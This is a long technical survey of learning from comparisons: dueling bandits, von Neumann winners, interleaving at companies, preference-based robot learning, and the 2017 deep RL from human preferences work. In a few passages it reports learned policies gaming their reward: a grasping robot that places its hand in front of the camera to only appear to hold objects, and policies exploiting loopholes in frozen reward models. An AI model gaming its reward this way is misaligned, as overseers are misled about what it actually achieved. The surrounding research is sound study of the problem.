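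Yue and Joachims therefore relaxed the condition. They multiply the best option's margin over the weaker option by a factor γ ≥ 1 before comparing it with the other two margins. A beats D by 4 points and B beats D by 6, which requires a γ of 1.5. The relaxed condition applies only to triples that include the best option, so it does not cover C, D and E, where C beats D and D beats E by 4 points each but C beats E by only 1.

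They also state that the table satisfies the triangle inequality, but the printed figures violate it. A beats E by 11 points, while the margins of A over C and C over E add up to only 6. Yue and Joachims say their results extend to margins that exceed the sum by a constant factor. The table has no error margins, so some of these departures could be noise.

The new algorithm, Beat the Mean, repeatedly takes the option with the fewest comparisons so far and compares it with a randomly chosen remaining one. This gives each option a win rate against the average remaining option. When the lowest win rate is clearly below the highest, the algorithm removes the worst option, deletes comparisons with it from the other options' records, and continues. In simulations with 500 options, Interleaved Filter's regret rose sharply once γ reached about 1.3, but Beat the Mean's did not.

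The guarantee is again proportional to log T, but it includes a factor of γ⁷, which is 17 for the arXiv.org table. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) found that one of their problems, with 64 options, needed a γ of 47.3, which makes the factor about 500 billion. The user also has to supply γ in advance, and the algorithm may pick the wrong option if γ is set too low.

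### Confidence bounds without a full ranking

Zoghi and colleagues dropped both conditions on the margins. Their algorithm, RUCB, needs only a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The rest may beat each other in any pattern. RUCB keeps an optimistic estimate of how often i beats j:

uᵢⱼ = (i's share of wins against j) + √(α log t / nᵢⱼ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j so far, t is the current round, and α is a constant above ½. In each round, RUCB picks a champion from the options whose optimistic estimates are at least ½ against every opponent. If no option qualifies, it picks one at random. It then picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion as the challenger, counting the champion's estimate against itself as ½.

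Suppose α is 0.51 and RUCB has reached round 10,000. An option that has won 40 of 100 comparisons with some opponent has an optimistic estimate of 0.62, so it could still be the best. With 400 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the estimate is 0.47 and the option can't be champion. As comparisons accumulate, RUCB increasingly often picks the Condorcet winner as both champion and challenger, and those rounds add no regret.

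The regret of RUCB grows in proportion to log t at every round t, and unlike the earlier algorithms, RUCB does not need to know the total number of rounds in advance. In simulations with up to 64 ranking functions, it eventually had one-fifth to one-tenth the regret of the best earlier method tested.

Its remaining assumption, that a Condorcet winner exists, may not hold either. Zoghi and colleagues drew subsets from 64 ranking functions and found a Condorcet winner more than 97% of the time, whatever the size of the subset. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar test with functions from a collection of 136 and simulated users seeking general information on a topic. In that test, the chance of finding a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the number of functions grew. Both results depend on models of how people click, and Dudík and colleagues considered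 theirs more realistic.

### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. Every option usually loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. If each pair is compared equally often, each option wins half of its comparisons overall. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although one option in each pair wins 75% of the time.

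Disagreement between people can produce a cycle even if everyone is consistent. If a third of users rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Disagreement alone cannot raise all three figures to 75%, however. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the three statements, so the percentages can add up to at most 200, and three figures of 75% add up to 225. At least a quarter of the people would have to give circular answers, perhaps because different features stand out in different pairs.

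Dudík and colleagues proposed choosing a lottery instead of a single option. A *von Neumann winner* is a lottery that wins at least half the time against any option. In the cycle, a lottery that gives each option a chance of one-third faces A as follows. It draws A and ties, draws B and wins 25% of the time, or draws C and wins 75% of the time. Its overall chance is

⅓ × 50% + ⅓ × 25% + ⅓ × 75% = 50%

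By symmetry, the same holds against B and C. No other lottery works. To win at least half the time against A, a lottery must draw C at least as often as B. Against B, it must draw A at least as often as C, and against C, it must draw B at least as often as A. All three conditions hold only if the lottery is equally likely to draw A, B and C.

A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that beats any opponent with probability at least one half. One always exists. In a game where two players each pick an option and the player whose option is preferred wins, both have the same choices, so neither can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees such a lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only such lottery always draws it. In over a million simulated sets of ranking functions, no von Neumann winner drew from more than five options, and most drew from one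 or three.

An older alternative is the *Borda score*, an option's average chance of beating a randomly chosen other option. In the cycle, all three scores are 50%. The Borda winner, the option with the highest score, always exists if we allow ties, but it may not be the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 51%, but B's score is 69.5%. Zoghi and colleagues preferred the Condorcet winner because users who choose directly between the two will pick it more often than not. The Borda winner is easier to find, because a learner can compare each option with random opponents and treat the wins as rewards in an ordinary bandit algorithm.

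Duplicating an option can also change Borda scores. If we add an exact copy of A to the cycle, C gains another opponent that it usually beats, and its score rises to 58%. B's score falls to 42%, making C the sole winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner changes only in that A's one-third probability is divided between the two copies.

To learn such a lottery, Dudík and colleagues ran two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, each designed to win as many comparisons as possible. The regret grows roughly as √T, even when the best option depends on the context. This version needs time and memory proportional to the number of policies, so they also gave versions that learn more slowly but can handle very large sets. Theorists later extended regret bounds to problems with many steps. Nash methods for language models are meant to find the same kind of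 lottery.

### What search and streaming companies adopted

Companies have widely adopted interleaving. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) studies it with data from two major commercial search engines. The introduction to Kohavi's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* mentions it among the experiments at Microsoft's search engine. The slides *Introduction to Interleaving Ranking Evaluation* list a 2017 post by Parks and colleagues on interleaving at Netflix.

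The main attraction is speed. The usual alternative is an A/B test, which shows each system to a different group of users. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that interleaving was 60 times as sensitive in ten experiments. At Airbnb, where people book rarely and an A/B test takes weeks, Zhang and colleagues needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic. Airbnb's engineers use interleaving daily to pick candidates, then put the best ones through an A/B test. The streaming company Spotify also recommends the method for ranking problems in *What is Interleaving?*

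None of these companies describes using a dueling-bandit algorithm to choose the pairs, though a company could use one without publishing it. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why Amazon's search team chose a different method. Regret is hard to translate into business terms. The algorithms also need many rounds, and software that keeps redirecting traffic without letting earlier rounds distort later ones. Finally, they look for a single winner, whereas the team wanted to rank all the candidates so that it could send several to further tests.

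Bi and colleagues instead tested all 45 pairs of ten ranking systems. The best system was in only nine pairs, so most comparisons were between two inferior systems, which a regret-minimizing algorithm would try to avoid. They found no statistically significant cycles, which is mild evidence for a consistent order among these systems, though several were too close to separate. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used the same design, comparing all ten pairs of five recommendation systems and applying a standard significance test.

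Streaming companies use ordinary bandit algorithms, with numerical rewards. *Netflix Artwork Personalization Through Multi-Armed Bandit Testing* (Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues) describes how Netflix used them to find the picture that earns a title the most plays. In *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, Spotify's engineers describe bandits that move traffic from weak versions of a product to successful ones. Both companies can measure the outcome they want directly, so they don't need to infer quality from comparisons.

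## Preference-based reinforcement learning before deep networks, 2011–2016

A dueling bandit algorithm compares options that take effect in a single step, such as two rankings of documents. A robot's behavior can last for hundreds of steps, and someone who prefers one run to another doesn't say which steps made the difference. Starting in 2011, several research groups built systems that learn from such judgments. The systems differed in what the expert compared and what the system learned from the answers.

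### Policies, preference relations and utilities

Wirth and colleagues divide the methods by what they learn. Some search directly for a policy that fits the comparisons. Others learn a *preference relation*, which predicts which of two actions is better in a given state, and then take the action that is preferred most often. The largest group learns a *utility*, a function that assigns a number to each trajectory or to each action in each state, and looks for a policy that maximizes it. The reward model in RLHF is a utility in this sense.

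A utility function can score trajectories that nobody has judged, so the system can train without asking the expert, but any errors in the utility function carry over to the policy. In 2013, Busa-Fekete and colleagues avoided using a utility function by treating each policy as an option in a dueling bandit problem. They discarded a policy once Hoeffding's inequality showed that it was probably inferior. According to Wirth and colleagues, this approach needs many comparisons because every pair of policies requires new ones.

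The choice of what to compare affects how much work falls to the expert and how much to the system. If the expert compares actions, the system only has to pick the preferred action in each state, but the expert has to foresee each action's long-term effects. Whole trajectories are easier to judge, but the system then has to work out which steps made the preferred trajectory better.

### Ranking a robot's demonstrations

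*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) grew out of work on robot swarms. An engineer can recognize when a swarm is behaving well, but may not know what reward each robot should get or how to demonstrate the right behavior. In preference-based policy learning (PPL), the robot performs a behavior and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The system fits a utility function to the rankings, then searches for a policy with a higher score, which the robot performs next.

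The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 weights. A small change to the weights can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and so alter the whole run, which makes them a poor basis for predicting what the expert will like. PPL uses the robot's log instead. It groups similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands into *sensorimotor states*, and describes each run by the share of time μᵢ that the robot spent in each state i. The utility is a weighted sum of these shares:

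U(μ) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ

If a run spends 40% of its time in a state with weight 2, 10% in a state with weight −1 and the rest in states with weight 0, its score is 0.7. To find the weights, PPL uses a ranking support vector machine, which minimizes

½ Σ wᵢ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − [U(winner) − U(loser)])

The second sum runs over the ranked pairs, and C sets the penalty for pairs that the utility ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by less than 1. Unlike the Bradley–Terry likelihood, this formula adds nothing for a pair once the winner leads by 1, and it doesn't give a probability of winning.

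PPL searches for a better policy by randomly changing the network's weights, running each variant and keeping the best. Sensorimotor states that no earlier run has visited have a weight of 0 in the utility, so visiting them adds nothing to a run's utility. To encourage exploration, PPL adds a bonus for runs that differ from those the expert has already seen.

In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. A search that used only the expert's rankings, without a utility, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an area together, PPL was about ten times as fast as that search. A utility based on the network's 121 weights gave no advantage in the maze. PPL saved the expert's time but not the robot's, since the robot tried about 70 variants in the maze for each one it demonstrated.

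Akrour and colleagues also proved that PPL converges on RiverSwim, an artificial problem. The learner starts at the left end of a row of N positions and has to reach the right end. Its policy specifies a move left or right for each position. Randomly changing the best policy so far has a probability of at least 1/(eN) of producing a policy that gets exactly one position further, or about 1 in 27 for ten positions. If the exploration bonus is small enough, PPL then selects this policy to show the expert. The proof depends on the problem's simple structure, in which the expert always prefers the policy that gets further, and does not cover the maze.

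### APRIL: choosing the most useful demonstration

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the bonus with an estimate of how useful each possible demonstration would be. The system repeats five steps:

1. The robot runs the selected policy, and the system records the share of time spent in each sensorimotor state.
2. The expert says whether this run is better than the best one so far, and the system keeps the winner as the new best.
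3. The system adds the answer to its list of constraints on the weights. Many different sets of weights usually still satisfy the whole list.
4. The system generates new candidate policies, runs them without showing them to the expert, and estimates the usefulness of each.
5. It selects the candidate with the highest estimate and returns to step 1.

The measure of usefulness is the *expected utility of selection*. For a run x, it is

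EUS(x) = average of max(U(x), U(best so far))

where the average covers every utility that fits the answers so far. Suppose two utilities are equally plausible, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. Run X would score 6 under both, while run Y would score 9 under one and 1 under the other. Y has an average score of only 5, but its expected utility of selection is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, compared with 6 for X. APRIL would therefore show the expert Y. If Y turns out to be bad, the expert can stay with the old run.

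With hundreds of sensorimotor states, the exact average is too expensive to compute. APRIL considers only the expert's two possible answers and fits one utility to each:

EUS(x) ≈ U⁺(x)/F⁺ + U⁻(best so far)/F⁻

U⁺ is the utility that the support vector machine finds if the expert prefers x, and U⁻ is the one it finds if the expert prefers the old run. F⁺ and F⁻ are the corresponding minimum values of the formula PPL uses to fit its weights. A high value means few sets of weights fit the assumed answer, so APRIL treats that answer as less likely. For a policy whose runs vary, the system averages the estimate over several runs.

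Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated tasks. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the cancer task, the policy sets a patient's drug dose over 12 months. APRIL needed about 15 comparisons on each task to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning took seven rounds on mountain car and two on the cancer task, but it began with a demonstration, whereas APRIL received only one bit of information per round.

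Viappiani and Boutilier had shown that maximizing the exact criterion gives a query close to the best possible one. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation loses this guarantee, and left APRIL's convergence as an open question. In an artificial test, the approximation became less accurate as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, and its advantage over random selection shrank.

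### Comparing actions in the same state

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues used comparisons between actions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, also from 2011. Their method improves a policy in rounds. For each sampled state, a simulator tries every action several times, following the current policy afterward. If trajectories starting with action a are significantly better than those starting with action b, the system records that a beats b in that state. It then trains a classifier for each pair of actions to predict the winner from the state. The new policy takes the action with the most predicted wins.

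The earlier method it built on used a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. If two of five actions are equally good and both clearly beat the other three, the earlier method learns nothing from that state, whereas the new one records at least six comparisons. On mountain car and a pole-balancing task, the earlier method's highest success rate fell as the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, while the new method's stayed about the same. Numerical rewards decided these comparisons, so the result shows that learning from comparisons can make better use of simulated data even when rewards are available.

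Cheng and colleagues also used a cancer model like APRIL's but compared treatments differently. APRIL's simulated expert added tumor size and toxicity together, which assumes a particular trade-off between them. For Cheng and colleagues, a treatment that the patient survives beats one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one treatment beats the other only if it does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Otherwise neither wins. A Bradley–Terry model cannot represent two treatments as incomparable, because it always assigns a probability of winning, and a probability of 50% means the two are equally good.

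On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy ranked better for survival than four fixed doses and random dosing. Training took 60 comparisons per state, because the system compared ten pairs of trajectories for each of the six pairs of actions that four possible doses allow. This is practical only if a program does the judging. Cheng and colleagues proved no guarantee for the learned policy, and left open when comparisons of single actions are enough to find the best policy overall.

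### Inferring the policy that the expert has in mind

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed the expert two short trajectories that start from the same state. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory is closer to what that policy would do. If d(τ, θ) is the expected distance between trajectory τ and the behavior of a policy with parameters θ, then

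P(expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = Φ((d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets the amount of noise. This is Thurstone's model, with closeness to the target policy as the score. With σ = 1 and distances of 2 and 3, the expert picks the closer trajectory 84% of the time.

The system begins with a normal distribution over possible policies and uses Bayes' theorem to update it after each answer. Wilson and colleagues tested two ways of choosing queries. *Query by disagreement* draws two policies from the current distribution and shows their trajectories if these differ enough. *Expected belief change* generates many possible queries and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most:

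Σ P(answer) × ∫ |P(θ | old data) − P(θ | old data and answer)| dθ

Suppose only two policies remain and they are equally likely. If the expert would say "left" 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other, either answer moves the probabilities to 90% and 10%, a total change of 0.8. If the expert would say "left" half the time under both, neither answer changes the probabilities. This rule scores questions only by the information they would provide, so unlike APRIL's rule, it may favor a question about two bad trajectories if the answer would rule out many policies.

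In mountain car, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 chosen by expected belief change. Choosing queries also helped considerably in a pole-balancing task, but made little difference in two others: the acrobot, a two-link robot that has to swing up into a handstand, where 25 random queries were enough, and bicycle balancing, where the system already started from informative states. Expected belief change was slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

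Query by disagreement adapts a classifier-training method that has theoretical guarantees, but Wilson and colleagues did not prove any for their version.

### Simulated experts and real people

Programs gave the answers in all the experiments described so far. In the maze, a rule selected the run that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Wilson and colleagues used a program that had access to the target policy and answered according to the same formula the learner assumed. These tests show how few answers can be enough when they fit the learner's assumptions, but not how well the methods handle people who get tired, change their minds or care about something the features leave out.

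Some later work dealt with this problem. In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Interactive Robot Education* adapted their approach to experts who make mistakes or lose interest, and their *On-board Robot Interactive Training* tested it in simulation and on a small robot called the e-puck. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2015 system by Kupcsik and colleagues in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person. The robot learned from people's comparisons and sometimes also from scores of 1 to 10. It improved for about 80 policy updates, but the number of comparisons is unclear.

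TAMER, the rival approach, uses direct scores, and its learner chooses the action it predicts will score highest. Knox and Stone (2008) found that with human trainers the learner cleared an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, learning about ten times as fast as the best systems without a trainer.

### Why the methods stayed small

A few dozen comparisons can determine a utility only if it has a simple form. Most systems that learned a utility used a weighted sum of features, which an engineer usually had to choose. PPL and APRIL avoided choosing features by hand by building sensorimotor states automatically, but they give the same score to two runs that visit the same states in a different order. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of ways in which the readings can vary independently. PPL's robot recorded ten numbers per step and ended up with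 fewer than 1,000 states. Ten independent readings with only three levels each would give 59,049 combinations, and a camera image has thousands of pixels.

Wilson and colleagues' method needs a meaningful distance between trajectories, which Wirth and colleagues consider hard to define when states have many dimensions. Its policies had 12 to 100 parameters, and the one for mountain car used eight features that the researchers had chosen, such as position, speed and their products. Cheng and colleagues' method needs a classifier for each pair of actions, so 17 actions require 136 classifiers. A language model choosing among 65,536 tokens would require about 2.1 billion. Both methods also need a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

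Some researchers tried more flexible utilities, including decision trees and Gaussian processes, but these could require more comparisons or much more computation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a deep network for the utility. According to Wirth and colleagues, this made the approach far more scalable but required many more comparisons.

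## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Google's AI lab DeepMind, used a deep network as the utility. It could take in the screen of an Atari game, which amounts to 28,224 numbers per step. Training it took hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so each one had to be quick and cheap.

### Three processes at once

The system has a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and three processes:

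1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of short clips from the policy's behavior and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while answers come in. As a result, the reward for the same behavior can change along the way. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected reward. Other researchers had already used these methods successfully with changing rewards.

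Each clip lasted one to two seconds, or 25 steps in an Atari game. The person could pick either clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell to half its initial level after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. This schedule gave the reward model a good start but saved some comparisons for situations the policy reached only later.

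The team also removed other clues about the goal. They covered the Atari score with a black box and hid the signal that an episode had ended, since ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals that falling matters.

### From judgments of clips to rewards for steps

The person judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The reward model r̂ gives each step a number, and the sum over the clip serves as its Bradley–Terry score:

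P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(Σ r̂(steps of clip 1) − Σ r̂(steps of clip 2))

No answer shows which step made the difference. But if clips in which the player hits an enemy ship usually win, whatever else they contain, the network can fit the answers by giving a high reward to the hit. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(clip 1 beats clip 2) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 beats clip 1)]

where the sum runs over all comparisons. If the person picks clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are ½. Without ties, the loss is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

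Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 for clip 1 and 0.2 for clip 2, which gives clip 1 a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1, 1.31 if they pick clip 2 and 0.81 if they call it a tie. The loss for a tie is smallest when the two sums are equal, so training on ties moves the sums closer together. The system discards pairs that the person can't compare, whereas Cheng and colleagues' method could leave two treatments unranked.

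Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preferences, because both clips have the same length. The constant would matter if the policy could end an episode early, since a positive constant would reward continuing and a negative one would reward stopping. In these experiments the learner faced one continuous episode, so the constant didn't affect which policy was best. The team normalized the reward to have zero mean and a fixed standard deviation.

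The formula assumes that people compare clips by the rewards inside them and ignore where each clip leads. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a wall. A clip that ends just before the crash contains no penalty, so it beats a clip in which the car escapes with a scrape. They propose comparing clips by regret, which in their usage measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have certain outcomes,

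regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest return obtainable from a state onward. Suppose each step costs 1 until the robot reaches a goal five steps away. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while two steps away from it have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the 2017 formula predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time. In an experiment with a simple grid world, it also predicted people's choices better.

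Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. This should have made the answers fit the formula better, though people may still have considered what would happen after the clip ended.

### A repair for careless answers

To allow for slips on easy pairs, which the Bradley–Terry model does not, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favor each clip, which gives

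P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(gap)

The table compares the two formulas. The last two columns give the loss when the rater picks the clip with the lower score.

| Gap | Chance that the better clip wins, Bradley–Terry | Same, with error term | Loss from an upset, Bradley–Terry | Same, with error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 3.05 | 2.38 |
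| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

With the error term, the predicted probability stays below 95% however large the gap in scores, and an upset adds less than 3 to the loss. The error term has an even larger effect on the gradient. At a gap of 10, an upset under the plain formula produces a nearly maximal gradient that pushes the two scores together. The error term makes this gradient more than 1,000 times smaller, so an answer that may be a slip barely changes the rewards.

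The repaired formula keeps the hidden scores but uses a different link function. Strictly speaking, it is no longer the Bradley–Terry model, because odds no longer multiply along a chain. A score gap of log 3 gives a 72.5% chance of winning, or odds of 2.64 to 1. For two such gaps in a row, multiplying the odds gives 6.95 to 1, but the formula gives 6.14 to 1 for the combined gap.

Christiano and colleagues set the rate at 10% without estimating it from the answers. None of their ablations removed the error term, and the simulated raters in those tests never slipped, so we don't know how much it helped. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use the same repair with an error rate α that they estimate from the data:

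P(i beats j) = α/2 + (1 − α)σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

They take the formula from Jerdee and Newman. Their raters are language models, which sometimes decline to choose between two options and say they are picking at random.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

The system trains an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. It puts their predictions on the same scale and averages them to get the policy's reward. For each model, the system also holds out some comparisons and adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on them between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The penalty helps keep the gaps between scores from growing without limit during training.

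To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs. The three models predict the winner of each pair, and the system keeps the pairs on which their predictions vary most. If the models give clip 1 a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the variance is 0.107. If all three give it a 50% chance, the variance is zero, even though every prediction is uncertain. The clips in such a pair may be equally good, in which case the models would learn little from the answer.

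Choosing questions on which three reward networks disagree resembles Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement, which used a probability distribution over policies instead. Christiano and colleagues would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the information, an approach for which they cited APRIL. When the networks disagree strongly, an answer could change the reward model, but the change might not improve the policy. Three networks also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

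### Robots and Atari games

The first tests covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right. With 700 human labels per task, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient on every task but one. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better. The contractors were told to prefer an upright robot, and this guided the policy better than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

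These tests show that the system can recover a stated goal from comparisons, but not that it can discover preferences nobody has put into words. The instructions told contractors what counted as good behavior for each robot and how to break ties. The true rewards were also simple enough that, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, a simpler reward model would have sufficed for these tasks. Each result from human feedback comes from a single run, and one of the authors supplied the labels for two of the tasks.

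With 1,400 simulated labels, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward function also gives reward for behavior that usually comes just before success, which guides the policy earlier. A reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that differences in reward scale, or a bonus that encouraged the policy to try varied actions, might also be responsible.

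Seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It eventually came close on Seaquest and Qbert, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. The team also collected 5,500 human labels per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Contractors sometimes made mistakes or applied different standards, and their uneven pace could leave many labels clustered around similar situations.

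With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg, who co-wrote the paper, were blunter in *Learning through human feedback* (2017), reporting that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

On Enduro, a racing game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score. A policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any reward under the true score. The contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking. But *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with nine games, found that human answers worked clearly worse than simulated ones on three games, partly because people tried to guide the policy in this way. In games that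 required much exploration, people favored clips that seemed to head in a promising direction, and the learned reward then left the policy stuck in repetitive behavior.

### Backflips and other goals without a score

The team also taught three behaviors for which the environment supplied no reward. A hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, each in less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The team labeled these comparisons itself and judged success from videos.

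OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. For comparison, the team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied a measure of backward rotation by a weighted sum that included the robot's height. This function also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team solved this by adding lines that helped people judge depth. More labels of the original camera view would not have been enough, because people couldn't see the error.

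### Removing parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues tested six changes using simulated answers, with 700 labels on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on Atari. One was the test with exact scores described earlier. Another used a single reward model with random questions, and a third removed the penalty on large weights. They graphed the results of the last two but drew no conclusions from them in the text.

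**Random questions.** Choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and did worse on the rest. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement, and dropped the method because it slowed the reward model's updates. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, attributed the mixed results to the tasks, arguing that careful selection adds little when random pairs quickly produce a good reward model or when the policy rarely generates especially informative behavior. Later results are also mixed. Selection by disagreement beat random choice in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) but not in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), while selection by uncertainty brought a modest gain in *LEMUR* (2026).

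Performance was poor when the system collected every comparison before training the policy. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The early clips came from an untrained policy, so the reward model had to estimate the value of behavior that was not in its training data. If it overestimated that value, the policy learned to produce more of that behavior. When comparisons continue during training, people see the strange behavior and can prefer other clips over it.

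Ibarz and colleagues later showed that the problem can occur even with a reward model from a successful run. They froze such models and trained new policies on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than those trained with continuing feedback. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The frozen models had been good enough for the first policy's behavior, but the new policies exploited loopholes that remained because the models received no further feedback.

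On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing the same number of clips. Longer clips were more useful per clip for training the reward model, but less useful per frame. People needed time to understand even a very short clip, so shortening clips below one or two seconds hardly saved any time. Above that length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, so the team looked for the shortest length at which this was true.

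### Twenty-five dollars of compute, thirty-six dollars of labels

Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because the cost of labeling was already comparable to the cost of computing. An Atari run took about a day on a rented machine that cost roughly $700 a month, so the computing cost was about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which came to $36 at the US minimum wage.

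The two costs add up to $61. An algorithm that needed a tenth of the labels would reduce the total to about $29, and one that needed a hundredth, to about $25. A better rule for choosing questions could therefore save at most $36 per run, and a more complicated rule would offset some of that saving by adding computing costs. This limit on savings is an economic reason to care less about the sample complexity of learning from comparisons.

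But the argument depends on cheap raters. If the task required a doctor paid $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, or 20 times as much as the computing. Leike, who was on the team, also wrote elsewhere with colleagues that the number of comparisons would still have to fall before the method could work on real-world problems, and OpenAI promised to keep reducing it. The conference version of the paper omits both the calculation and the claim about diminishing returns.

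Labels remained a substantial expense as models grew. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labeling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for leading models. Their figure excludes the computing used for research and covers many kinds of human data besides comparisons. It does not show how much a better method of choosing comparisons would save, but it weakens any general claim that labels and computing cost about the same.

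### Debts to earlier work, and the missing theory

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and a 2014 system by Akrour and colleagues, and that they asked for feedback in much the same way as Wilson and colleagues. They described their main contribution as scale. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues but used less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole trajectories.

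Because the clips came from ordinary training runs, the two being compared usually started from different states, unlike Wilson and colleagues' trajectories. One clip might look better only because the player was already in a stronger position. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to ignore any advantage the player started with, such as more remaining lives.

The paper cites no work on dueling bandits. This omission makes sense for regret, because a bad clip wastes only a few seconds of a contractor's time. Sample complexity would have been more relevant, since the paper's stated goal includes "making as few queries as possible to the human". Christiano and colleagues did not formalize this goal or prove a bound on the number of queries. Instead, they trained the robots with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels and compared the results.

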